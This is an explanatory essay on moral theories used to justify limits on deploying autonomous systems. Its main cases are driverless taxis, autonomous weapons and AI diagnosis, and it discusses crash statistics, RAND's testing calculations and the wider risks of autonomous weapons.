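# Moral theories as grounds for limiting the deployment of autonomous AI systems

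## What does it mean to limit deployment on moral grounds?

An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, selects and carries out actions with little or no further human decision. Examples include driverless cars, some missiles and sentry guns, and software agents that operate a computer for someone. Philosophers, lawyers, soldiers and engineers disagree about when people may deploy such machines, and most of their arguments draw on one of two traditions in moral philosophy. Consequentialists hold that acts or rules are right or wrong only because of how good or bad their outcomes are. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong, or do wrong to particular people, even when those acts would bring about the best outcome.

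The longest public dispute over such limits has been about weapons. A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and in 2014 governments began regular talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Conventional Weapons. In *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017) trace both developments and find that supporters of a ban make both consequentialist and deontological arguments.

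A limit on deploying an autonomous AI system rests on moral grounds when its defenders think that the deployment would be wrong without it. Limits can also have non-moral grounds. For example, a city might cap the number of driverless taxis to protect its parking revenue, and a manufacturer might hold back a product for fear of lawsuits.

### Autonomy and deployment

Much of the debate about weapons starts from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a policy directive under which a weapon is autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator", and the January 2023 version dropped "human". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the change, but it makes little difference because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person. In the White House's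 *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year.

Under the 2023 directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected the individual targets or specific groups of targets it engages. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A missile sent after one column that an officer has picked out on a screen is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same missile is autonomous if it is sent to look for any tank of a given model in a valley. An autonomous weapon still counts as autonomous when a person supervises it and can stop an engagement, and the directive puts such weapons in a sub-category called operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

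Whether a weapon already in service is autonomous can depend on how it is used. Brimstone, a British air-to-ground missile, is autonomous when the aircraft's crew gives it a search area and leaves it to find armoured vehicles there, but not when someone marks the target with a laser. The Super aEgis II, a fixed robotic gun built for the border between North and South Korea, can fire by itself in one mode and needs a human "go" command in the other. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, is harder to classify. Its operators can in principle veto a launch, but they have only a split second to do so, and Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that the system is autonomous in practice.

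Autonomy in this sense depends on both what a system can do alone and how much of that its operators let it do, so it is not a fixed property of the machine. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, describes the American definitions as based on the operator's role rather than the weapon's sophistication. For example, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out an entire mission unaided, but their operators reportedly still make the final decision to attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

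Countries have not agreed on a definition of "autonomous", and some definitions are much stricter than the American one. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the word for systems that can understand "higher level intent and direction", and in 2016 the British delegation in Geneva said that autonomous weapons "do not, and may never, exist". A treaty banning autonomous weapons in that sense would have applied to almost no weapons that armies then owned. The American definition is more useful for questions about deployment because it covers machines already in use.

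Whether a civilian system is autonomous also depends on the task. A driverless taxi steers, brakes and picks its route, while the passenger chooses the destination and the company chooses which streets it serves. A hospital program that reads scans may flag an image for a radiologist or send the patient home.

Deployment means putting a system to use where it can affect people outside its developer's control, as distinct from building or testing it. The Pentagon's nearest term is "fielding", which covers operational use but not tests, exercises or experiments. A system can be deployed in the moral sense even if its developer calls the use a test. For example, a company may describe its first months on public streets as a test, but its cars are already deployed for moral purposes because they share the road with cyclists who have no connection to the company.

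### The machine's conduct and the decision to use it

Whether a driverless car should be on the road at all is a different question from what it should do in an emergency. Public discussion has often focused on puzzles of the second kind, such as whether a car whose brakes have failed should hit a wall or a pedestrian. Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) separates what people should do with AI systems, considered as tools that humans make and use, from what the systems themselves should do, which is the subject of machine ethics.

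Whether to limit the deployment of an autonomous system is a decision for people, such as a transport commissioner, a general or a company's board. It is a separate question from how the system should behave, which is the subject of machine ethics. A car might follow the best rule anyone can write for a brake failure and still not be fit for the road, because its brakes fail too often or because nobody will compensate the people it hits. Conversely, a clumsy rule for brake failure is a weak reason to keep a car off the road if its brakes fail once in a billion miles.

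The moral theory that guides a decision about deployment need not be the one that guides the system's behavior. A consequentialist official may well prefer cars that obey rigid rules because pedestrians can predict what they will do. The official needs evidence of how a system behaves, but has to justify the human decision to allow or limit its deployment.

### A city decides whether to license driverless taxis

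In an invented city of a million people, road crashes kill 20 people a year. A company applies to run driverless taxis there. The city's engineers estimate a 90 per cent chance that the taxis will work as promised and cut annual deaths to 12, and a 10 per cent chance that a hidden software fault will raise them to 40.

A consequentialist multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. The expected number of deaths with the taxis is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 40 = 14.8 a year, or 5.2 fewer than without them. The full sum also includes injuries, travel time and drivers' lost wages. An act consequentialist applies this test to the particular decision and, if the other effects roughly cancel out, concludes that the city should grant the licence. If the fault then appears and 40 people die, the decision will have turned out badly, but on the expected-outcome version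 of the theory it was still right, given what the city knew.

A rule consequentialist looks for the licensing rule that would do the most good if cities generally followed it. If forecasts in such applications tend to be too optimistic, a rule that lets every city act on its own forecast will admit many bad fleets, and a rule that requires a year of independent testing may save more lives overall. The city should then refuse for now, even though refusing is expected to result in 5.2 more deaths. Act consequentialists find those deaths hard to justify when the city's forecast is a good one. Rule consequentialists usually reply that officials are often wrong even when they are confident.

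Deontologists agree that 5.2 lives matter, but they deny that the subtraction settles the question. Some of their reasons are agent-centred, based on the duties and intentions of the person who acts, and others are patient-centred, based on the rights and claims of the person acted upon. Amoroso and Tamburrini divide the deontological arguments about weapons the same way, into those based on the obligations of commanders and operators and those based on the rights of potential victims. In the city, a pedestrian has a right not to be run over, which is a claim against whoever puts the taxis on the street. Unlike a passenger who books a ride, the pedestrian has not accepted any of the risk.

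Many such reasons are pro tanto, meaning they count against the licence but can be outweighed. A constraint is stricter because it forbids a kind of act even when doing it would produce more good. Suppose the company could find the hidden fault only by staging near-collisions with unwitting pedestrians. The experiment might well save lives on balance, but most deontologists would forbid it because it uses people to test the system without their consent. Those who accept threshold deontology would permit it if enough lives were at stake.

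The scope of moral constraints depends heavily on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Many deontologists think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If the city refuses the licence, 20 people die in crashes it failed to prevent, while if it grants the licence, about 15 die, some of them hit by taxis it authorised. Anyone who accepts the distinction cannot simply compare these totals. It is debatable how far the distinction applies to a licensing office, because the office neither builds nor runs the taxis and already licenses the human drivers.

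Deontologists also distinguish harm that someone intends, as a goal or as a means to one, from harm that someone only foresees. Regulators who license autonomous taxis foresee some crashes but don't intend them, while an army that sends out a weapon to find and shoot soldiers intends their deaths. Most deontologists permit some intended killing in war, so this distinction alone does not condemn the weapon, but a person who accepts it can consistently license the taxis and oppose the weapon.

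Contractualism, whose best-known defender is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is the view that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one affected could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare objections one person at a time and, in the standard version, do not add them up. Suppose the taxis' cameras are bad at recognising wheelchairs. Every resident now has a 20-in-a-million chance of dying on the road each year. With the taxis, the risk would be 100 in a million for each of the city's 10,000 wheelchair users and about 14 in a million for everyone else. The expected number of deaths is still 14.8 a year. But a wheelchair user can object to an added risk of 80 in a million, while no one else's risk would fall by more than about 6 in a million. Contractualists disagree about whether risks are the right thing to compare. If they are, the wheelchair users can reasonably reject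 a principle of licensing whatever lowers total deaths, and the city should wait for better cameras.

Philosophers usually classify contractualism as deontological because it holds that other people's gains do not always cancel one person's complaint. A consequentialist can also count the unfairness of the wheelchair users' extra risk as a bad outcome, but enough saved lives will then outweigh it.

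### Forms a limit can take

The simplest limit is a ban. In 2014 the European Parliament called for a ban on the development, production and use of weapons that strike without human intervention. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic want a treaty that would combine prohibitions with regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, American policy contains no such ban. A moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. A city might, for example, ban driverless taxis until other cities have collected two years of crash data.

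A conditional licence allows deployment if the system passes certain tests, as under the Pentagon's directive. An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Some classes are exempt, many of them supervised defences against objects rather than people. The officials who approve fielding must verify that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, that someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change in algorithms, mission, environment or targets can require a fresh review, so the approval covers a particular use as much as a machine. The deputy secretary can waive the process in cases of urgent military need. The directive's glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting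 the mission's objectives, but it doesn't specify what makes a level acceptable, which is a moral question.

A staged release expands use in steps. Self-driving taxis might run with a safety driver, then without one in a few quiet districts, then across the city, with the crash record reviewed at each stage.

Requiring a human decision leaves the machine in service but keeps some choice for a person. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision of this kind to the annual US defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. The effect of such a requirement depends greatly on which choice the person keeps. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the "human judgment" that American policy requires can mean that a person assesses the surroundings and decides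 to deploy a weapon that then operates alone. Campaigners for "meaningful human control", which means enough direction of the weapon to attribute its actions to people, often want more.

Limits can also vary with the setting. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but opposes them in close ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians.

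Companies, as well as governments, set limits. In early 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Trump's June memorandum then made it policy that no commercial entity should be able to block the use of an AI system on which American personnel depend. Part of this dispute is about who may impose a moral limit, which is a separate question from whether the limit is a good one.

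People can support the same limit for different reasons, and the difference matters once the facts change. Two officers might support a rule that a person must approve every strike on a human being, one because he thinks people catch mistakes that software misses, and the other because she thinks that killing someone without a human decision wrongs the victim. If trials later show that the software makes fewer mistakes without the approval step, the first officer should change his mind, but the second need not.

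Ramos is hard to place here. As a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, even though he had consistent information from air support, radio intercepts and snipers. He grants that AI might have flagged the error, but he still wants a human to decide, partly because he thinks machines cannot judge such situations. Yet he also stresses that he immediately told his commander that he was responsible.

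The proper scope of a ban also depends on the reasons for it. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that arguments from peace and collective welfare have trouble justifying a ban on every lethal autonomous weapon, since some pose no significant threat to either. Arguments from the rights of victims easily cover those weapons, but they give little reason to ban a drone swarm that attacks uninhabited infrastructure, even though such an attack could start a war.

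### The taxi, the weapon and the general-purpose model

Three cases raise most of the difficulties. One is the driverless taxi, where harm is a side effect of a useful service. Its record can be compared with that of human drivers, and a city that regrets licensing it can revoke the licence.

A weapon that picks human targets is meant to cause harm. The people it may kill have not consented to the risk, some of them may be civilians, and the enemy is trying to deceive it. Such weapons may already be in use. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous munition, and Just Security cites reports that the drone can find, choose and attack a target without an operator.

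Releasing a general-purpose AI model that can act on its own differs most from the other cases. Such a model can write and run software, use websites and pursue a goal through many steps, and its developer does not train it for any single task. Customers choose the task, the setting and the amount of supervision, so the developer decides whether to release the model before its degree of autonomy is settled. This problem already arises in military use. Scale AI, a defence contractor, promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step actions alongside commanders, and according to Just Security it is unclear where that falls among the Pentagon's categories. If a developer also publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it cannot recall the copies the way a city can recall its taxis.

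## Is it enough that the system does less harm than people do?

The simplest consequentialist condition permits deployment when it will probably lead to less harm than leaving the work to people:

*expected harm with the system < expected harm without it*

Driverless taxis would meet this condition in the invented city, where 14.8 road deaths a year were expected with them and 20 without them. The condition treats deaths caused by software and by drunk drivers as equally bad, and it does not depend on how the machine reaches its decisions. Most of the difficulty lies in estimating how much harm to expect with and without the system.

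### Filling in the two sides

The system could be compared with average drivers, sober and attentive ones, or the best, and the choice can change whether it counts as less harmful. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, put the human death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles and noted that 41 per cent of fatal crashes involved alcohol. If all those crashes would disappear without drunk driving, and drunk drivers cover a negligible share of the miles, the sober rate is about 0.64. An autonomous car with a rate of 0.87 would then be 20 per cent safer than the average driver but about a third more deadly than the sober one. Both assumptions make sober drivers seem safer than they are, so the true gap between average and sober drivers is smaller, but it could still decide a close case.

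For a consequentialist, the right baseline is whatever would happen otherwise. A driverless taxi that takes people home from bars at 2 a.m. should be compared partly with drunk drivers, because it replaces some of them, while one that puts taxi drivers out of work should be compared with taxi drivers. Most researchers use the average human driver because states keep the records for it. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as a Google project, also tests its software against a model of a driver who is never impaired and is always watching the hazard. But nobody can calculate a crash rate for real drivers like this without knowing how many miles they drive, and those figures don't exist. Public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers are also missing.

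Some critics want a higher standard than human performance, regardless of how much harm people would otherwise do. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard "way too low". By contrast, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, objected in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the record of human drivers.

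We also have to decide which harms to count. Waymo counts a crash if it injured anyone, inside or outside the taxi, whoever was at fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car struck him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A count that ignores fault includes deaths like his. Ignoring fault seems right for this purpose, provided that the figures for human drivers include the same kind of case, because a consequentialist cares how many people get hurt, regardless of who is to blame.

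The formula contains no confidence level, so a city that follows it strictly acts on its best estimate, even a shaky one. There are still consequentialist reasons to demand more certainty. The estimate often comes from the company that wants the licence, a bad decision may be hard to reverse, and a few more months of testing may produce much better information. But demanding more certainty also has a drawback. Kalra and Paddock distinguish between concluding that the cars are safer when they are not and failing to notice that they are. The usual 95 per cent standard guards against the first error, while the second harms people whom a safer car would have spared.

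### RAND's two calculations

Kalra and Paddock wanted to know how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. If *R* is the probability of driving one mile without a death, the probability of *n* such miles in a row is *R*ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that a car is no deadlier than human drivers, testers need a run so long that a car exactly as deadly as they are would complete it only 5 per cent of the time. Setting *R*ⁿ = 0.05 gives

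*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*)

With 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the easy case, in which nobody dies. A fleet that has some fatal crashes but is 20 per cent safer than human drivers must cover about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion to have an 80 per cent chance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent, if it is close to the human rate, takes 8.8 billion miles. Demonstrating a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion miles, which the report calls "almost ludicrous". Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20 per cent improvement in the injury rate. The human death rate also changes over time. In the United States it was 1.73 per 100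 million miles in 1994.

These figures were influential, but they apply only to a narrow question. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) called the question crude and regretted that the report ignored aerospace work from almost 25 years earlier. Phil Koopman called it dated in the same exchange. A mileage total also provides little evidence about the safety of a car whose software has recently changed.

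A year later Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves estimated how many lives would be lost by waiting. They modelled 500 possible futures, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of them. In the first, consumers can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The cars improve to 90 per cent safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every future they modelled, and over the short term in most of them.

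The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars learn by being driven in large numbers. If developers can learn as much from simulation and small fleets, waiting does less harm. Kalra doubted that regulators should simply take the earliest date, because a public backlash after one bad crash could stop the industry. She thought the right answer was "probably somewhere in between". RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded Nuro, a robotics company developing driverless vehicles, and stated that neither he nor his employers influenced the work. The first scenario has not happened. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020, but nobody could buy a car that drives itself everywhere.

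The two studies are hard to combine. The second favours releasing cars that are 10 per cent safer, but by the first study's calculations, nobody could confirm so small a reduction in deaths before release. Kalra and Groves admitted that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. The sensible response is to release cars in pilot schemes and revise the rules as the evidence comes in, as Kalra and Paddock had already proposed.

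### The record of driverless taxis

By June 2026 Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company's researchers counted its crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, and calculated a comparison rate for human drivers from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas. They excluded freeways and gave more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most. They also raised the human injury figure because Americans fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police.

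Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. This is 82 per cent fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance driven. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing a serious injury or death over that distance, while Waymo had about three. Waymo also had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end crashes.

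An independent study used less data and came to a similar conclusion. For *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) collected the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, which left 736 crashes, and then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each. They found that 22 per cent met this test, including 64 crashes involving Waymo cars with no driver. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than human drivers', and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

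The reduction varied widely between cities. It was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. Waymo itself reports a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco, but only for injury crashes. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes people would report may partly explain why the 35 per cent figure is so low.

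Waymo's cars have a much lower rate of injury crashes than the average human driver, and a stricter baseline, such as sober drivers, would probably not change that. Sober drivers would match Waymo's rate only if alcohol accounted for more than four-fifths of human injury crashes. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 per cent fewer than recent human-driven models.

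Waymo says it has driven too little to compare deaths separately. Over its 271.3 million miles, the national rate in the 2016 RAND report implies about three deaths. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would still have about a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without one, which is why RAND's figure for a perfect record is so close to Waymo's mileage. The drop in serious crashes makes fewer deaths likely, but nobody has directly measured a reduction in deaths.

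The results also do not cover driverless cars in general. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so the IIHS researchers could not calculate a rate for rivals such as Zoox. Waymo's figures pool many versions of its software, make no adjustment for the time of day, and come from cities with little snow. A regulator in Minneapolis considering another company's fleet can conclude that large reductions are possible, but still needs evidence that this company has achieved them.

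The condition also concerns total harm, while crash studies compare rates. If cheap taxis lead people to travel more, the total can rise as the rate falls. At Waymo's rates, replacing a million human-driven miles prevents 3.1 injury crashes and adding a million new miles causes 0.67, so the total rises only if the taxis add more than about 4.6 new miles for each mile they replace. The break-even point therefore depends on how much human driving the taxis replace, which makes Waymo's argument that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80 per cent too simple. If the taxis replace 1 per cent of human driving, growth of about 4.6 per cent would cancel the benefit. Even so, a taxi service seems unlikely to add 4.6 new miles for each one it replaces.

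### The same comparison for weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument of this kind for autonomous weapons in 2010. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching car because waiting could be fatal. A robot can take that risk because its loss would be only financial, so its commanders can demand more certainty before it fires. Arkin thought such machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than the average human soldier.

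The philosopher Erich Riesen relies on a weaker premise in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA. He requires only that autonomous weapons respect the laws of war as well, on average, as drones and other systems in which a person chooses the target. Bradley Strawser had argued in defence of drones that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends this principle to psychological harm and to "moral risk", the risk of becoming culpable for a wrongful killing. He concludes that such a state ought to use autonomous weapons if they treat civilians no worse and spare its soldiers more of these harms than any alternative could.

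Riesen's most unusual step is to count culpability as a harm. He imagines a drone strike that would kill three terrorists and three civilians, and asks whether one commander or a panel of 11 people should decide on it. He prefers the panel even if both would make the same mistake, because he thinks the badness of guilt, like that of pain, grows faster than its amount. It is therefore better, on his view, for a hundred people to bear a little guilt each than for one person to bear all of it. He thinks autonomous weapons spread guilt in the same way, among designers, testers and regulators. A critic can reply that guilt is often a fitting response to killing civilians, and that causing less guilt does not make a policy better.

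Riesen also argues that machines could protect people on the other side. An army could use non-lethal force more often if its own troops were not in danger, and he cites John Canning's proposal for a machine that would target weapons rather than the people holding them. Whether autonomous weapons do less harm depends on which harms are counted. An impartial consequentialist has to include the deaths of enemy soldiers, and a weapon that spares civilians and its own side may still kill more people in total if it is very good at killing combatants. Most defenders of such weapons reply that those deaths are justified in a just war, but this relies on a moral claim about who may be killed, which a comparison of harms cannot establish.

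Riesen opposes a ban on autonomous weapons and supports further research, but he does not claim that armies should use them, all things considered. He regards their reliability as an empirical question. Much less evidence is available than for taxis, since no public record of autonomous weapons is comparable to Waymo's mileage and crash files. A good record in one campaign is also weak evidence about the next, because an enemy who learns how a weapon recognises its targets will try to fool it.

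### Diagnosis and prescription

Medicine shows a different gap between performance and harm. In October 2026 Microsoft announced results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, order tests and argue before giving an answer. Its developers published the results in *Science* and in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system and a group of physicians worked through simulated cases step by step. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time. Physicians were right 36 per cent of the time with textbooks and internet searches and 22 per cent without them, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

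Revell (2026) states in his headline, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, that the comparison was with generalists. In a hospital, specialists or a team would usually handle such difficult cases, so the fair baseline there is the team. In a town without specialists, it may be a lone generalist or no doctor at all.

Even with the right doctors in the comparison, a system that makes fewer mistakes can still do more harm. Out of 100 hard cases, the system gets 17 wrong and the physicians with references get 64 wrong. If its average mistake does more than about 3.8 times as much damage as theirs, it does more harm overall. That could happen if a doctor who is unsure tells the patient to come back in a week, while the system gives a confident wrong answer and nobody follows up. The system's mistakes could also be less harmful than the doctors', and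 we can't tell from the scores which is true. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients.

The cases are also unusual, because each has a known answer and the journal chose it for being hard. Most people who see a doctor have something common or nothing serious, so a system that is excellent at spotting rare diseases might send many healthy patients for needless biopsies. Real patients also forget symptoms, or leave things out because they are embarrassed. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should provide better evidence. But Microsoft presents the system as help for clinicians, and good results in that role would not show that it could safely work alone.

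Letting a system work alone is easier to justify when the task is simple. A state might, for example, let an AI write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards until the 500th, and then check a weekly sample.

The early stage catches mistakes before they reach anyone, so the state can learn, with little risk to patients, how often the AI errs. But the number of patients is too small to rule out rare harms. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for cars, 100 patients without a serious harm would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 per cent, and 500 would lower that limit to 0.6 per cent. If the AI's choices seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing no case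 among the first 500. The better reason for loosening review so quickly is that a poorly chosen acne cream rarely does much damage, though the same timetable would be reckless for chemotherapy.

### Twenty people who would have lived

Suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year in a region, and that driverless cars would reduce the figure to 60. Suppose also that 40 of those 60 people would have died under human driving too, but the other 20 would have lived, because the software makes mistakes that people rarely make. Switching to driverless cars would then save 60 people and kill 20 others, but the net figure of 40 lives saved doesn't show those 20 new deaths.

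The 20 people killed by the cars seem to have a complaint. They died because of a policy that someone chose, and telling their families that total deaths fell does not answer it. A consequentialist will reply that if the region kept its human drivers, 60 other people would die because of that choice and would have the same kind of complaint. On this view, refusing the cars for the sake of the 20 gives their lives more weight than those of the 60, even though the groups differ only in which kind of driver would have killed them.

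This reply is strongest when nobody can tell in advance who the 20 will be. If the new risk is spread evenly, each resident's chance of dying on the road falls from 100 in a million to 60 in a million, so even those who later die had a better chance of surviving with the cars than without them. Investigators could not identify most of the 20 afterwards either, since they can seldom tell whether a human driver would have avoided a particular crash. Whether residents must agree to the exchange before anyone makes it is a separate question.

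If the new deaths fall on a group that people could have identified beforehand, the reply is much weaker. Suppose all 20 deaths are among 50,000 children who take a school bus. Each child then has a 400-in-a-million chance of dying from the new kind of crash alone, which is four times the region's old average, and other people get the benefit.

The example resembles real incidents. Waymo's taxis have driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing in Atlanta and Austin, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reported that most of the incidents had occurred after the date on which Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place. Chen (2026) also covered the regulator's doubts in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo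 robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these incidents do not appear in any count of injuries. They still add to the expected harm, because a car that passes a stopped school bus could hit a child.

Consequentialists can accept the children's complaint as a reason to look for a better option. The region could keep the taxis away from bus routes at school times and lose very little of the benefit. Without such an option, a consequentialist who cares only about the total would have to accept the children's deaths for the sake of the larger number of people. Many people think the theory is wrong about this.

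### From permission to duty

Act consequentialism requires whichever available act has the best expected outcome. If licensing driverless taxis is the best option, refusing to license them is wrong, just as licensing them would be wrong if they were dangerous. This is more demanding than the way many people read the condition, which is that a company may deploy a system that does less harm than people, but does not have to. Delay also harms people. Waymo estimated that its cars prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days when they were covering 4 million miles a week.

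But the formula compares only two options, and a city usually has more. Suppose that in the region with 100 deaths, driverless cars would reduce the number to 60, lower speed limits and better crossings would reduce it to 50, and both measures together would reduce it to 35. The cars pass the test, but a city that licensed them and did nothing else would be choosing the least effective of the three options. It might also do better by waiting six months for a software fix. So doing less harm than people is not enough even for a consequentialist, who also has to ask whether another option would do even less. Waymo rightly says that cities can have both driverless cars and safer streets, but a city with limited money and political attention may have to decide which comes first.

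A duty to deploy would also require more than most of its supporters intend. If driverless cars were available everywhere and much safer, the same reasoning would favour banning human drivers, unless the loss of freedom and the cost to people who could not afford the change outweighed the lives saved. Most deontologists avoid this result because they think duties to prevent harm have limits. A company that decides not to develop a safer taxi fails to help people but usually does not wrong them. A regulator who blocks one without good reason is harder to excuse, since she stops others from helping. The duty Riesen defends is narrower than the consequentialist one, because a state owes it to its own soldiers and only in a just war.

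## Which effects beyond the single use should count?

Arkin and Riesen defend autonomous weapons mainly by their expected effects in battle. Guglielmo Tamburrini (2016), in *On banning autonomous weapons systems*, distinguished narrow consequentialist arguments like these from wide ones. Narrow arguments cover only a weapon's effects where armies use it, while wide arguments also cover what happens elsewhere because armies have it, such as arms races, wars that would not otherwise have begun and a weaker nuclear deterrent. The distinction also applies to civilian systems. A narrow assessment of driverless taxis would include crash rates, and a wide one would also include the closure of bus routes whose passengers had switched to the taxis.

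Consequentialists have no principled reason to count only effects on the battlefield, since a death is equally bad wherever it occurs. Anyone who does so has to assume that the weapons will not much change the world outside the battles they fight in. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this assumption is weak, and they seem right, because other states will want a weapon that saves many soldiers' lives. But rejecting the assumption shows only that wider effects exist, not how large they are or even that they are bad on balance.

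### The wide case against autonomous weapons

The most familiar forecast is that governments will go to war more readily if machines do the fighting. In democracies, voters and legislators restrain governments partly because they fear losing soldiers. The Austrian delegation told the 2014 meeting in Geneva that "putting soldiers' lives at stake makes States think twice". Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Syria in 2013, when the American and British governments gave up plans for an attack that voters and legislators opposed.

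The example is awkward because the public objected even though President Obama had proposed a limited strike without ground troops, which put few American lives at stake. The reasoning also applies to cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, which already keep soldiers out of danger. Autonomy mostly adds scale, because a state no longer needs a pilot for every drone. Some of the wars that become easier to start may be justified, such as an intervention to stop a massacre, and a consequentialist has to count those too.

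Another worry is that the weapons will spread. In 2015 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who favour a ban, warned delegates in Geneva about mass production by rival states and sales to oppressive regimes and terrorists. Human Rights Watch had pointed out that even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, whereas robots would obey. A machine without emotions lacks the reluctance that sometimes stops a massacre, though defenders of the narrow case count its lack of fear and anger as an advantage. The Human Rights Watch forecast seems better supported than the one about Syria, since soldiers have refused such orders many times. It is less clear that a treaty would keep the weapons from a dictator who is willing to break it.

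The committee also feared that rival systems might react to each other in ways neither side had predicted, or that hackers might trigger one. Fighting could then escalate before anyone understood why.

The gravest forecast is Amoroso and Tamburrini's suggestion that large swarms flying at supersonic or hypersonic speeds might destroy an enemy's nuclear arsenal before the enemy could retaliate. Deterrence depends on the expectation of retaliation, so a state that could prevent retaliation would have a reason to strike first. Such a swarm would also have to find submarines hidden at sea, and nobody has shown that one could. But a government that merely fears such an attack may put its missiles on higher alert, which makes a mistaken launch more likely.

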